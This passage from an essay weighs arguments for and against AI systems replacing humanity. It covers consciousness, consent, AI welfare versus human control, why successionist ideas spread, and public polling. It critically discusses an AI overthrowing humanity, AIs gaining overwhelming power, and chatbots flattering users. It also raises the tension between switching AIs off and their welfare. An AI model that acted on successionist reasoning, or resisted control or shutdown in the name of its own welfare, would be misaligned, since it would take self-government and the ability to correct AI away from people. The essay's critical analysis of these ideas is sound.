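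Some people don't feel this partiality at all. One reader of the essay felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time, and expected neither to be much like people today. Asked by another reader whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and a robot, the first reader said they planned to have no children and to spend the time on other things, including robots. An appeal to partiality can't persuade somebody who doesn't feel it. But that person still has neighbours who do, and the neighbours' claims don't depend on how far away the future is.

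### What would make AI successors valuable?

For anyone open to AI succession, it matters a great deal whether the successors would be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with advanced technology and great wealth but nobody conscious to enjoy them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Scott Alexander describes a bleaker future in *Should The Future Be Human?*. An AI whose only goal is paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips, with no consciousness, art, philosophy or any science beyond what the task requires. It erases the records of human history because they contain useful atoms.

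Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. An AI trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, and companies can train it to deny having them. In arguing for human extinction, Shiller assumes that artificial minds would be conscious, though he calls it "a very reasonable stance" to hold that people could never know. Suppose that an AI civilisation would be twice as valuable as a human one if it were conscious and worthless if it weren't, and that the chance of its being conscious is 40%. Its expected value would then be 80% of a human civilisation's, so replacing humanity would be a bad bet.

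With a 60% chance, the same calculation favours AI, but it would favour waiting even more. If the successors' civilisation could last a million years, delaying it for a century to study consciousness would shorten it by about a ten-thousandth, whereas replacing humanity with unconscious machines would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

Consciousness wouldn't be enough to make an AI a good successor, because a conscious being can want dreadful things. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would be a good successor, one that people should be happy to leave the future to. People tend to merge these questions, but a conscious AI might deserve kindness and still be a terrible successor, as many people would be.

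Christiano thinks that comparing AI with children misleads optimists, and that it would be just as accurate to compare it with the companies people create. Optimists imagine their mechanical children spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art. He finds it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading instead and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. This seems a better comparison than Hanson's for AI systems that companies train and sell, since commercial success has shaped them much more than anything like parental love has.

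He thinks the idea of a good successor that lacks human values deserves study, partly because such an AI would be a useful fallback if people couldn't align AI with their own interests. But people still have trouble telling whether a chatbot is flattering them, and recognising a good successor would take much more knowledge.

How successors come to power matters too. If a man murders his uncle and spends the inheritance on hospitals, the hospitals do good, but he has still committed murder, and the murder is a reason to wonder what he will do next. Likewise, an AI that overthrew humanity and then built a happy civilisation would have wronged billions of people. Before that civilisation existed, the overthrow would also be strong evidence that the AI's values were not as good as its makers had hoped. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary and Shiller's ban on force are therefore central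 to their arguments.

### Who would have to agree?

Shiller thinks extinction could be gradual and comfortable. It would certainly be slow. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a generation of 2 billion people would shrink to one person after 31 generations, or about 900 years.

Human extinction would also be almost impossible without force. Suppose that 99% of people stopped having children and 1% had enough to replace themselves. There would be 20 million people in each generation indefinitely. If the 1% had three children per couple instead, their numbers would pass 2 billion within twelve generations. People who wanted children would have most of the children, and many would probably raise them to want the same. Voluntary succession might realistically produce a world with many AIs and a smaller number of humans.

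People alive now have claims that don't depend on how happy their replacements would be. They have children and projects, and much of what they do makes sense only if someone comes after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls the continuation of human life after their own deaths the "collective afterlife". A scientist working on a cure that will take eighty years might give up if she learned that everyone would become infertile tomorrow.

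Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses Scheffler's idea to argue for making artificial successors. If people's lives get some of their meaning from human-like lives that continue after their deaths, artificial beings could supply that meaning, perhaps more dependably than biological children. This might console the scientist if the artificial beings needed her cure, or at least understood why she had cared about it. It would do little to console a grandfather who was looking forward to particular grandchildren. Danaher's argument also works if humans continue alongside their artificial offspring, so it supports creating such offspring more than it supports replacing humanity with them.

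In an appendix to his essay, Kulveit also argues that succession would in practice need force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all future humans and against the wishes of their ancestors. The first argument is strong, but the second needs more care. If merely possible humans have claims, it isn't obvious why merely possible AIs have none, as Shiller would point out. Ancestors' wishes don't settle the question either, since few people think our ancestors should have had a veto over religious tolerance or votes for women, though many of them would have been horrified by both.

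The objection is strongest when it is about who decides. One guest at Faggella's party, a biologist, wanted people to merge with AI and then take it "off the leash", and he expected only a select group to make it through the change. The few dozen guests were free to hold any view on this, but a company that acted on his would be deciding for eight billion other people. Teslo raises the same objection to a handover to a benevolent AI, because she can't see what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

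Sutton told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one particular way, because other people will want something else and the result will be conflict. He was warning people who want to control AI, but the warning applies at least as strongly to anyone who builds a successor that the rest of the world hasn't asked for. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals for mutual benefit. That is attractive, but it requires many parties strong enough to say no, and a superintelligence that held most of the world's power would be an extreme form of centralisation.

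### Treating AIs well without giving up the future

People who reject succession still have to decide how to treat AIs that might be conscious. Carlsmith discusses this in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers filming grizzly bears in Alaska and telling them he loved them, until a bear killed him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness and agrees that the bears deserved care, but thinks he was wrong to suppose that caring for them made him safe.

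Carlsmith wants people to approach AI with the same gentleness and a better sense of the danger. He also thinks they should extend to AI some of the habits that let people with different values live together, such as tolerance, fair dealing and respect for boundaries. People usually respect a neighbour's fence even if they don't share his religion. These habits can apply to an AI whose goals seem pointless, and people would want a more powerful AI to have them too.

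People could try to protect the welfare of AIs without handing the government over to them. They could avoid training methods that seemed to cause distress, let an AI refuse abusive work, and keep the weights of retired models so that a later generation could make amends.

Citizenship, which Sutton has suggested for some AIs, is much harder to combine with human self-government than protection from cruelty is. In a country with 50 million human voters, an AI that could run 60 million copies of itself would win every election if each copy had a vote and they all voted the same way. The law could give all the copies a single vote, but lawmakers would then have to decide how different two copies must become before they count as two citizens. Protecting more copies from cruelty doesn't dilute anyone's vote.

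Keeping AIs under human control can still conflict with treating them well. Testing an AI, correcting its values and switching it off would be serious things to do to a person. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* asks what would happen if keeping humans in control caused an enormous amount of suffering for AIs. If AIs can suffer, that would be a strong reason to change how people treat them or to stop making so many, but not a good reason to make them more powerful than everyone else before anyone knew what they would do.

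### Why do successionist ideas spread?

Kulveit's essay is mainly about why people might come to believe in succession. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could kill everyone, yet think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines may make their talents pointless, fear being on the wrong side of history, or have learned to associate technology with progress. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of these tensions by making the builder a hero and giving the future a happy ending.

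He thinks such stories arise in a culture without anyone designing them. People recombine old ideas, and the versions that relieve the most discomfort spread, whether or not they are true. The material for these stories includes disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, the image of AI as a child and the belief that progress can't be stopped. AI itself may contribute to them. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious do better if users think AIs have rights, while companies train their official assistants to seem harmless.

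*Alignment and succession* also blames some local causes, including San Francisco, where there is squalor on the pavement next to gleaming machines, and a feeling common among mathematically gifted people that abstract truths are purer than human life. These observations are shrewd but would be hard to test.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he says his account of why it spreads doesn't depend on whether it is true. For example, a doctor may believe in vaccination partly because it makes her feel useful, but vaccines still work. Richard Ngo, who made the "second species" argument, objected in the comments that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments. He added that someone could write a very similar essay about why people believe in AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the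 ideas of people who expect doom. Another reader regretted having produced material that could be used in such a dispute.

Researchers could check one implication of this account. Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people who work on advanced AI or are close to those who do, so successionism should be more common among them than among, say, equally well-educated bridge engineers. But such a difference could also arise because people who find the idea appealing choose to work on AI.

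### What do other people think?

Philosophers often say human extinction would be much worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because it would also destroy humanity's whole future. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether other people agree in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought extinction was the worst, but in the basic version of one study, only about 23% thought the difference between losing 80% of humanity and losing everyone was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%.

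The answers changed with the details. When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, about 47% thought the final step was the greater loss. When the researchers said that survivors would go on to a future better than today's in every way, 77% did. So people care about the lost future, but thinking about billions of deaths tends to distract them from it. This is a problem for Shiller, who hopes that a painless extinction would be easier to accept, since removing the deaths made more people notice what else would be lost. But the researchers didn't describe a future full of happy AIs to anyone, so the study can't show whether people would have accepted one as a substitute.

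In a later set of five studies, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, Caviola and other psychologists found that people wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but didn't put it above everything else. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority.

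Polls about advanced AI are closer to the subject. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to animals and digital minds, surveyed a total of 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans, yet 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. Some people must therefore have wanted nobody to create sentient AI, but wanted it protected if somebody did, which is close to Carlsmith's position.

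In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI. It found that 64% thought developers should not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible with little regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it is not neutral, and its question was about safety rather than replacement. A successionist could say that respondents were picturing a dangerous AI and might feel differently about a wise and happy one. But most of the public seems to want proof of safety before superhuman AI is built, whereas Faggella's guests were discussing whether people should still exist afterwards.
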